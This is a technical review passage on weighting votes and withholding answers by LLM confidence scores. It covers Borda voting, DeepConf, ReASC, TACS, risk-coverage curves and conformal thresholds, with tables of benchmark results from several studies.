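Confidence scores averaged over a long trace differ by only a small fraction of their size, so weighting by them gives traces nearly equal votes. A trace with a mean confidence of 14.75 gets 98% of the vote of one with a mean of 15. Confidence in the final answer alone can be even less useful as a weight. Bahuguna found that when a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common answer, the sample's answer typically still had a log-probability lead of at least 20. Its probability was therefore almost exactly 1, so weighting by it would give dissenting and majority samples equal votes.

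### Borda voting

Kang and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using ranks. They sort the N samples by self-certainty and give the sample with rank r

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p votes,

where rank 1 is the most confident. With p = 0, every sample has one vote, which is majority voting. As p grows, the top sample outweighs all the others together, and the method becomes best-of-N selection. In the five-sample example, the right answer loses by 10 to 5 with p = 1 and by 30 to 25 with p = 2, then wins by 125 to 100 with p = 3.

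A link to best-of-N selection helps explain how much Borda voting can achieve. With many samples, one that scores above a share H of the others gets votes in proportion to H^p, which is also its chance of beating p random rivals. An answer's share of the Borda vote is therefore its chance of winning a best-of-(p + 1) selection. Suppose p = 1 and the model gives only one wrong answer besides the right one. The right answer then wins the vote if best-of-2 selection would be right more than half the time. From the formula for two samples, this requires:

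| AUROC on the question | Share of samples that must be right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.615 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 29% |

The best token-probability scores in Zhou and colleagues' test had an average within-question AUROC of 0.615. At that AUROC, Borda voting with p = 1 changes the outcome only when the correct answer has between 44% and 50% of the samples. A larger p can let the correct answer win with a smaller share, but it also gives more weight to a few wrong answers with high confidence scores.

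The measured gains are small too. On MATH with 64 samples, Kang and colleagues' Borda voting reached 64.1%, compared with 63.4% for majority voting.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tried Borda voting on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. With eight samples per GSM8K problem, Borda voting's accuracy was between 29.8% and 32.2% for values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, with no clear trend, compared with 31.6% for majority voting. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Borda voting reached 14.7% at best and majority voting 16.2%.

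### Discarding traces before the vote

A more drastic option is to let only the most confident traces vote. In the five-sample example, keeping the top 20% leaves only the right answer. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, ranks the traces by one of several confidence measures, such as tail confidence, the average over the last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the top 10% or 90% and weights their votes by the same measure.

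To test it, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per problem with each of five models, drew 512 of them for each vote and averaged the results over 64 draws. The problems came from GPQA-Diamond and four mathematics competitions: AIME 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 rounds of BRUMO (the Brown University olympiad) and HMMT (the Harvard–MIT tournament). These are the averages over 23 combinations of model and question set:

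| Confidence measure | All traces vote | Top 90% vote | Top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 83.0% | – | – |
| Mean over the whole trace | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the trace | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.9% |

Weighting votes without discarding any barely changes accuracy, as expected when the weights are nearly equal. Discarding 90% of the traces improves accuracy, but only when the measure covers more than the opening of each trace. Filtering by the first tenth of the trace lowers accuracy, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that early tokens are weak predictors of which answer is right.

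The averages hide large gains and losses. Each cell below gives the accuracy of majority voting, then of DeepConf with the top 10% by tail confidence:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 / 93.3 | 82.3 / 87.4 | 93.2 / 93.3 | 69.6 / 83.9 | 72.5 / 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 / 86.7 | 82.6 / 75.7 | 80.9 / 81.4 | 60.0 / 63.8 | 63.8 / 65.7 |
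| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 / 89.4 | 80.1 / 80.2 | 93.3 / 91.2 | 63.3 / 62.9 | 72.2 / 72.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.7 / 96.7 | 95.3 / 95.9 | 87.3 / 84.6 | 89.9 / 88.2 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.7 / 97.4 | 97.0 / 99.9 | 86.7 / 89.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | – |

Accuracy rose in 16 combinations and fell in six. DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four fifths of the total improvement, and the average gain over the other four models was only 0.4 points. The best-known result, GPT-OSS-120B's rise from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025, is a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The same model lost slightly more than one problem on HMMT. DeepSeek-8B's gain of about four problems on HMMT is much harder to dismiss. Repeating the draw 64 times reduces the noise from sampling traces, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

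Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confidently wrong, where the filter removes the traces that would have outvoted the wrong answer. The choice of confidence measure can make this much worse. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest mean confidence cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 80.3%.

Keeping 90% of traces is safer than keeping 10% but improves accuracy little. Fu and colleagues compared the two settings on the four competitions, scoring each trace by its lowest window. Keeping 90% changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. Keeping 10% raised it by up to 9.4 points in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and competition and lowered it by up to 4.7 in the other eight. No single setting was best for every model. Keeping fewer traces steadily improved DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 but reduced Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025,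 while Qwen3-32B did best on HMMT with the top 25%. An operator therefore needs some graded questions to choose the cutoff, even though DeepConf requires no training.

### Stopping unpromising traces early

Filtering finished traces saves no computation. DeepConf's online version saves some by abandoning a trace as soon as its confidence drops too low:

1. The model generates 16 complete traces for the question, and the system records the lowest window confidence in each.
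2. The system sets a threshold that only the top 10% of these traces would pass (DeepConf-low) or that the top 90% would pass (DeepConf-high).
3. The model generates further traces one after another. If the latest 2,048-token window of a trace falls below the threshold, the system stops it and discards its vote.
4. Sampling ends when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

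The lowest window suits this purpose because a trace's minimum cannot rise as the trace gets longer. Once a window falls below the threshold, the filter would discard the trace even if it were finished. Tail confidence, by contrast, is unknown until the trace ends.

The table shows accuracy, with the share of tokens saved relative to 512 full traces in brackets:

| Model and questions | Majority voting | DeepConf-high | DeepConf-low |
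|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.4% (41%) | 86.4% (69%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 63.6% (19%) | 64.5% (44%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

Much of this saving comes from ending the vote early rather than cutting traces short. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, Fu and colleagues found that cutting traces short saved about 3% of tokens with DeepConf-high and 30% with DeepConf-low. Also ending the vote early under the 95% rule raised the savings to 56% and 67%. Plain majority voting could use a similar rule without confidence scores, so the comparison with 512 full traces overstates what the scores contribute.

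### Tests by other researchers

Li and colleagues also tested DeepConf on Qwen2.5-0.5B. With eight samples per GSM8K problem, weighting all the votes gave 30.9–33.4% accuracy, depending on the confidence measure, compared with 31.6% for majority voting. Keeping only the most confident 10%, DeepConf's aggressive setting, gave 19.7–26.6%. A tenth of eight samples is less than one, so this filter leaves almost no votes to count. This is a reason not to use the aggressive setting with few samples, but it is little evidence of how DeepConf performs with 512. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised majority voting to 41.3%, a much larger gain than any confidence score gave.

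Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested confidence scores as vote weights on larger reasoning models (9 to 120 billion parameters). They measured each score's within-question AUROC for five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Tail confidence had an AUROC above 0.7 in three of the 20 combinations of model and problem set, and below 0.5 in six. For Ministral-3-14B it was between 0.35 and 0.42 on every set, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones, and keeping only the most confident traces would tend to discard the right answers.

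Iwase and colleagues' own weight, prefix consistency, doesn't use token probabilities. They cut each trace after three quarters of its length, let the model write a new ending, and give more weight to an answer that comes up both times. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science questions, right answers reappeared 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. They prove that if there is only one wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote, given enough samples, when its share of the samples exceeds the wrong answer's reappearance rate divided by the sum of both rates. Here that threshold is about 25%, compared with 44% for Borda voting with a typical token-probability score. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, including all four with Ministral. Even counting the extra tokens it generates, it typically matched the best accuracy of majority voting with less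 than a quarter of the tokens.

DeepConf also beat majority voting in other comparisons, by varying amounts. The averages in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) imply a lead of about 3.7 points for keeping the top 10% of samples by tail confidence, but only 0.6 points for weighting votes by mean confidence. This again suggests that filtering matters more than weighting. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. With ten samples, the best variant completed 43.8% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

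### Confidence as a reason to stop sampling

*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReASC, which uses confidence mainly to decide how many samples a question needs. ReASC first samples one answer and averages the confidence of that answer's lowest-scoring 10% of windows. If the average is above a threshold, it returns the answer without sampling more. With 128 graded examples, it sets the threshold at the average confidence of correct answers, or higher if needed to make at least 90% of accepted answers correct. Without graded examples, it fits two bell curves to the confidence scores from a batch of questions and treats the curve with the higher average confidence as the correct answers.

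If the first answer fails this test, ReASC keeps sampling and uses a modified version of an older stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency. Let v₁ be the votes for the leading answer and v₂ the votes for the runner-up. The older rule models the leader's long-run share of their combined votes with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is at least 95%. If all the samples agree, this probability is 1 − (½)^(v₁ + 1), which is 93.8% after three samples and 96.9% after four, so the rule stops at four.

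ReASC replaces each vote with max(1, exp(0.7z)) votes, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's confidence exceeds the average. An answer one standard deviation above average counts as two votes, so two such answers are enough to stop if they agree. No answer counts as less than one vote, so the weights mostly make sampling end sooner. The average covers many questions, so the extra votes go largely to answers on questions that are easy for the model. Both stages can therefore benefit from confidence scores being higher on easy questions.

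Kim, Yang and colleagues tested ReASC on five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and four sets of questions, allowing up to 16 samples. The table gives examples for the version without graded examples, with the computation saved relative to 16 samples in brackets:

| Model and questions | 16 samples | Adaptive-Consistency | ReASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.1% (62%) | 92.0% (69%) |
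| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 80.6% | 80.8% (48%) | 81.2% (57%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Omni-MATH | 16.1% | 15.8% (7%) | 15.3% (22%) |
| Gemma-3-27B, GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 45.7% (46%) | 47.2% (56%) |

ReASC always used the least computation, usually with little change in accuracy. But in 19 of the 20 combinations, counting votes alone achieved more than half of ReASC's saving. The exception was Llama on Omni-MATH, where ReASC also lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

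The single-answer stage worked best for strong models on easy questions. It accepted 41% of Gemma-3-27B's first answers to GSM8K, and 99.4% of those were correct. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, it accepted 18% of first answers, and 88% of those were correct.

### Early scores for sampling, late scores for voting

Zhou and colleagues' method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), uses different parts of a trace for the two decisions. It uses the beginning, which shows how hard the question is, to set the number of samples. TACS keeps sampling until it reaches a target of 32 traces whose average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens meets a threshold, or until it has sampled 256 traces in total. Hard questions therefore get more samples than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for each model using separate questions.

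The end of a trace is a better indicator of whether its answer is right, so TACS uses the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. All traces vote, including those that missed the early threshold. TACS ranks them by their average logit gap over those tokens and gives each a weight equal to its rank, with the least confident trace ranked 1. This is Borda voting with p = 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested each part with and without the other. These are averages over five models and three question sets:

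| Number of samples | Majority voting | Votes weighted by late confidence | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 for every question | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early confidence | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The early scores save 82.4% of the tokens but lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The late scores raise accuracy by about one point without saving any tokens. Weighting the votes by a score from the whole trace gives roughly two thirds of that gain, so using only the last 500 tokens adds just 0.3 to 0.4 points.

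The saving looks large partly because the baseline of 256 samples per question uses a lot of computation. The last small gains from majority voting can take most of the computation. In Iwase and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B needed about 107,000 tokens per science question to get 90% of the improvement that voting eventually gave, and 2.5 million to get 99%.

The benefit of late weighting depends on the model. These are the changes in accuracy compared with majority voting on the same traces, in percentage points:

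| Model | 256 samples | Number set by early confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.02 | +1.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.68 | +1.07 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +2.27 | +2.58 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.04 | +0.50 |

The larger Gemma model and GPT-OSS-20B gained least, and they also had the lowest within-question AUROCs for the logit gap. The larger Gemma model also had little room to improve, since it already scored about 91% with majority voting.

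## Withholding low-confidence answers

Selection and voting always return an answer, even when every sample is wrong. Withholding low-confidence answers can avoid such errors, but a stricter confidence threshold also withholds more correct answers.

### Risk and answer rate

Each threshold gives an answer rate (the share of questions answered) and a selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Plotting selective risk against answer rate for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means answer rate.

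Suppose a model answers ten questions. Sorted from most to least confident, its answers are right (1) or wrong (0) in this order: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.

| Answers returned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

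The risk is 20% if the system answers half the questions and 40% if it answers them all. The AUROC is 0.83, because 20 of the 24 correct–incorrect pairs are in the right order.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, here 0.189. A random order would give 0.4 on average, the model's overall error rate. A perfect order, with the six right answers first, would give 0.113. This minimum is above zero because a system that answers everything has to return the wrong answers too. Excess AURC is the AURC minus this minimum, here 0.076.

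A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. In the example, returning four answers instead of five raises the risk from 20% to 25%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a condition that rules this out, called rank-calibration. For any two thresholds, the answers that score between them must be wrong at least as often as the answers that score above the higher threshold. This condition is weaker than ordinary calibration because it concerns only the order of the scores.

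Error rates are comparable only when models answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of all questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at withholding, because the second might also be 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

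AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained three models to answer factual questions more accurately, AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence score. In many of those 28, AUROC got worse. AURC is therefore a good measure of a whole system but a poor way to compare confidence scores from different models.

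### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ and silence earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

Suppose a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and withholding an answer scores zero. The system should then answer whenever p, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds a threshold of 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4, and 95% for λ = 19.

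A confidence threshold applies to each answer separately, while a target risk limits the average error rate over all the returned answers. If the estimated probabilities of being correct are accurate and spread evenly between 80% and 100%, a threshold of 80% gives an average error rate of 10%. An operator who set that threshold to get an average error rate of 20% would withhold more answers than necessary.

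The rule requires calibrated probabilities, and the AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a score assigns 0.9 to a group of answers that are right 60% of the time. With λ = 4, the system returns them and loses 1 point per answer on average, whereas withholding them would score 0. The AUROC could still be high if the score ranked the other answers well.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a filter will return many answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applied a calibrated filter to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter returned 40.2% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. At 0.85, it returned only two answers, both correct, which is too few to be of much use.

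### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn the cost rule into a measure of stated confidence, the Behavioral Alignment Score. They write the penalty for an error as t/(1 − t), so that the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least t. A system that trusts a stated confidence s answers for every t up to s. Averaging its earnings over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives

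- s for a right answer,
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, while a right answer never scores more than 1. If an answer given with confidence s has probability p of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when the confidence equals that probability (s = p). A system that never answers scores 0. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so results can depend heavily on how an evaluator caps the highest confidence values.

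BAS can separate models that look alike on other measures. These are results on SimpleQA for two of the twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%, which hardly affects the calibration error but lowers the BAS a lot. All twelve models scored above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but below zero on SimpleQA, where acting on their stated confidence was worse than withholding every answer. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current best, so their scores may be out of date even if the comparison of measures isn't.

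Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and using the most probable one, raised its BAS on SimpleQA to −0.25. Using graded answers to recalibrate its stated confidence raised the score to 0.024. A system that gave every answer the same confidence of 19.4%, Llama's accuracy, would score about 0.020, so recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence but left the confidence scores with almost no information about which answers were right.

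### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator could instead put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to withhold an answer, but models follow such instructions poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models withheld more answers as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o still withheld 47% at a threshold of only 10%. The paper also cites a test in which models withheld about the same share of answers whatever penalty the prompt stated. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards gave better results.

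Training works better than prompting, but it fixes the answer rate. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, rewards a right answer with 1, silence with 0 and an error with −1. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an external threshold, on three models and three sets of factual questions. For an unchanged model with overall error rate r₀, the risk at answer rate c is

r₀/c − d · (1 − c)/c,

where d is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the ten-answer example with half the answers returned, r₀ is 0.4 and d is 3/5, so the risk is 0.8 − 0.6, or 20%. A model trained to abstain can also lower the risk by getting more answers right, which subtracts a further term.

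At matched answer rates, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a threshold on mean log-probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, so Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied a threshold to a correctness probe. The risk was lower than TruthRL's in 17 of 27 comparisons, and 1.5 points lower on average. This average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the risk was 5 points lower; on the other two models it was slightly higher than TruthRL's.

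The stronger argument for an external threshold is that it gives more control over how often the model answers, since it can be changed quickly without retraining. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, and a higher reward didn't always lead to more abstention.

### Confident errors and strict targets

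An uncertainty score can have a good AUROC and still fail to meet a strict error target. Suppose 50 of 100 answers have a semantic entropy of zero because all the samples agreed, and 8 of those 50 are wrong. The other 50 have higher entropy, and 42 of them are wrong, but their entropy values don't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The AUROC is a respectable 0.84. But the 50 answers with zero entropy are tied, so no threshold can separate the 8 errors from the rest, and the lowest error rate the system can reach on the answers it gives is 16%.

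Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many answers had zero entropy, some right and some wrong. They compared semantic entropy with their prompt-only correctness probe. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA, with the rank correlation between the two scores:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.752 | 0.823 |
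| AUROC, correctness probe | 0.813 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Neither score is best for every model, and the moderate correlations between them suggest that each contains information the other lacks. For Qwen, the probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Phillips and colleagues therefore combined the two scores using logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability.

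The clearest failure was Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, half of which it answered correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.811, but neither it nor two entropy-based scores that need less compute could bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Thresholds tuned for strict targets let through far more errors than intended. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.791, but improved the excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114.

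Phillips and colleagues use target calibration error to measure how far the actual risk is from the target. They tune the threshold for each target risk between 5% and 30% on one set of questions, measure the actual risk on another, and average the absolute differences. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe reduced the error from 7.1 points to 6.1. Because the differences are absolute, the measure penalizes a risk below the target as much as one equally far above it.

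They conclude that adding the probe generally helps. Their detailed results support this for cheap scores more than for semantic entropy. Out of 12 combinations of four models and three question sets, the number that improved was:

| Score combined with the probe | Lower excess AURC | Lower target calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 9 | 8 |
| Predictor of semantic entropy from the prompt | 11 | 8 |
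| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 7 | 5 |

On MedicalQA, where the models got only 17–23% of answers right, adding the probe to semantic entropy nearly tripled Ministral's target calibration error, from 0.196 to 0.532. Each test set had only about 150 questions, and a strict threshold returns answers to only a fraction of them, so one extra error can change the measured risk by several percentage points. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their answers were short. Confident errors clearly limit how low the risk can go, but whether a probe reliably lowers it is less certain.

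### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Tuning a threshold until the error rate on graded answers meets the target is too optimistic. The observed rate is only an estimate, and taking the loosest threshold that passes favours thresholds whose estimates happen to be low. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, replace the observed rate with an upper bound:

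1. Collect questions like those the system will receive, generate one answer to each, then grade and score the answers.
2. Choose an acceptable risk α, a small failure probability δ and, before looking at the grades, K candidate thresholds.
3. For each threshold, count the n answers it would return and the k errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that fails with probability at most δ/K.
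5. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Dividing δ by K corrects for trying K thresholds, since the chance that at least one of the K bounds fails is then at most δ. If k of n answers are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound on the error rate, k/n + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)). The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually tighter. It is the error rate at which a sample of n answers would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly δ/K.

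Suppose a threshold returns 200 graded answers, 10 of them wrong (an observed error rate of 5%), and δ is 5%. With a single candidate threshold, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 8.3% and Hoeffding's is 13.7%. With 100 candidates, they rise to about 12% and 18.8%, so the same data can no longer meet a 10% target. Strict targets also need many graded answers. Even with one candidate and no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound needs at least 29 returned answers to fall below 10%, 59 to fall below 5% and 299 to fall below 1%.

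Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy on seven models, splitting the questions randomly into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are results for five of the models on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The answer rate at 5% covers only the splits that produced a threshold.

| Model | Error rate with every answer returned | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Answer rate at 5% | Answer rate at 10% |
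|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 29.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 23.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 | 71.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62.1% | 99.9% |

At the 10% target, risk on the test halves averaged between 8.6% and 9.2% for all seven models. At the 5% target, Llama could answer more questions than the larger Qwen model despite making more errors overall, presumably because semantic entropy was better at ranking Llama's answers.

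The guarantee is more limited than these figures suggest because it covers all runs of the procedure together, including those that end without a threshold, rather than the successful runs alone. When few runs succeed, those that do are more likely to have succeeded by chance. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold for a 5% risk target, and the average risk in those 14 was 5.5%.

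The experiments also depart from the proof. Dong and Shinnou skip the division by K and appeal to fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm instead checks every score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes. The results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover the procedure that produced them. On TriviaQA, an "error" is an answer the grader rejects because its sentence similarity to the reference is below 0.6.

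### When the questions change

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the graded ones. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when they don't. They used ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a target risk of 10% and a failure probability of 5%. The calibration questions were one third easy, one third medium and one third hard. In the test, half the questions were hard and only a sixth were easy. The table shows how often the measured risk exceeded 10% in 500 trials:

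| Model | One threshold for all questions | A threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The excess was often small, since Qwen's average risk was 9.9%. But the operator had accepted a 5% failure rate, and the threshold failed nearly half the time. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the same score that the threshold uses, so the failure could have been an artifact of that definition. When they defined difficulty by another model's score, a single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2–7%.

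A single threshold failed in 9–11% of trials even when the mix of questions didn't change. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Trying 100 thresholds without correcting for how many they tried probably also contributed, and some of the failures must be due to noise in the half of the data used for testing.

Their own method guarantees the target for every group at once. It arranges the groups in a tree (for example, all questions at the top and difficulty levels below) and divides δ by the number of groups. It first checks a new question against the threshold of its most specific group. If the question doesn't pass, the method tries the broader group's threshold, which they set using only questions not already answered under the narrower groups' thresholds. On ARC this removed every failure for Qwen and Llama, but Qwen's answer rate fell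 from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%. The risk dropped to about 2%, far below the 10% allowed, so the method withheld many answers unnecessarily.

Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold as thoroughly as changing the questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then kept that threshold when they switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The risk rose to 20.3%, twice the target. Resetting the threshold with the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Rewriting the prompt in formal language made almost no difference.

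Applying a threshold to a different set of questions usually reduced the number of answers rather than their accuracy. With a threshold from the much harder MMLU-Pro set, Llama answered 28.8% of ARC questions and the other two models answered none. Setting Llama's threshold on new graded questions from ARC raised its answer rate to 55.9% with 100 questions and 70.4% with 500, but 25 questions were too few to certify any threshold.

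Random grading mistakes also made the system withhold more answers. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels lowered Qwen's answer rate from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% lowered it to 8.5%, because most flips marked a right answer as wrong. A grader that mostly errs by accepting wrong answers would make the system withhold fewer answers, and the guarantee would not reveal the problem.

### Withholding the winner of N samples

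A system can use a score both to choose and to withhold answers by picking the most confident of K answers and returning it only if its confidence reaches the threshold. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) evaluates models this way and calls the method best-of-K abstention. The threshold needs to be set carefully because the selected answer has a higher score than a typical sample, whether or not it is correct.

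Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and never answers the other half correctly. A threshold lets through 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. With one sample per question, the system returns right answers to 40% of the questions and wrong answers to 2.5%, so the risk (the share of returned answers that are wrong) is 6%. With 16 independent samples, nearly every solvable question and 56% of the unsolvable ones (1 − 0.95¹⁶) yield at least one answer above the threshold. The risk rises to 36%, even though the model, score and threshold are the same.

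Real samples for one question tend to have similar scores, so the shift is usually smaller than this. Whatever its size, the shift can be corrected by running the whole procedure, including selection, on the calibration questions and setting the threshold on the selected answers. Each question then contributes one graded example, however many samples were drawn, and changing N requires a new threshold. A per-prompt score avoids the shift because all samples for a question have the same score. Its threshold should still be retested, because selection changes how often the returned answer is right.

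Kim and colleagues used the winning answer's score directly as the probability that it is correct. Their verifier reads all the samples together. On AIME problems with 64 samples, its scores for the answers it chose were better calibrated than those of verifiers that judge each sample alone. This is plausible, since a verifier that reads all the samples can lower its score when their answers disagree. But each verifier was evaluated on the answers it chose, so part of the difference may come from which answers those were.

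### Two applied systems

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much work a system could do without human review. The company Egen AI ran the study on benchmarks, not in live use. A small Gemma model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of which asked it to find an answer in a given passage, and got 81% right. The last three columns show the share of answers that each score could release while keeping their accuracy at the target:

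| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor on the hidden state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Random forest on the question and answer text | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Mean log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya, a model built for yes-or-no decisions | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
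| The same Gemma model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

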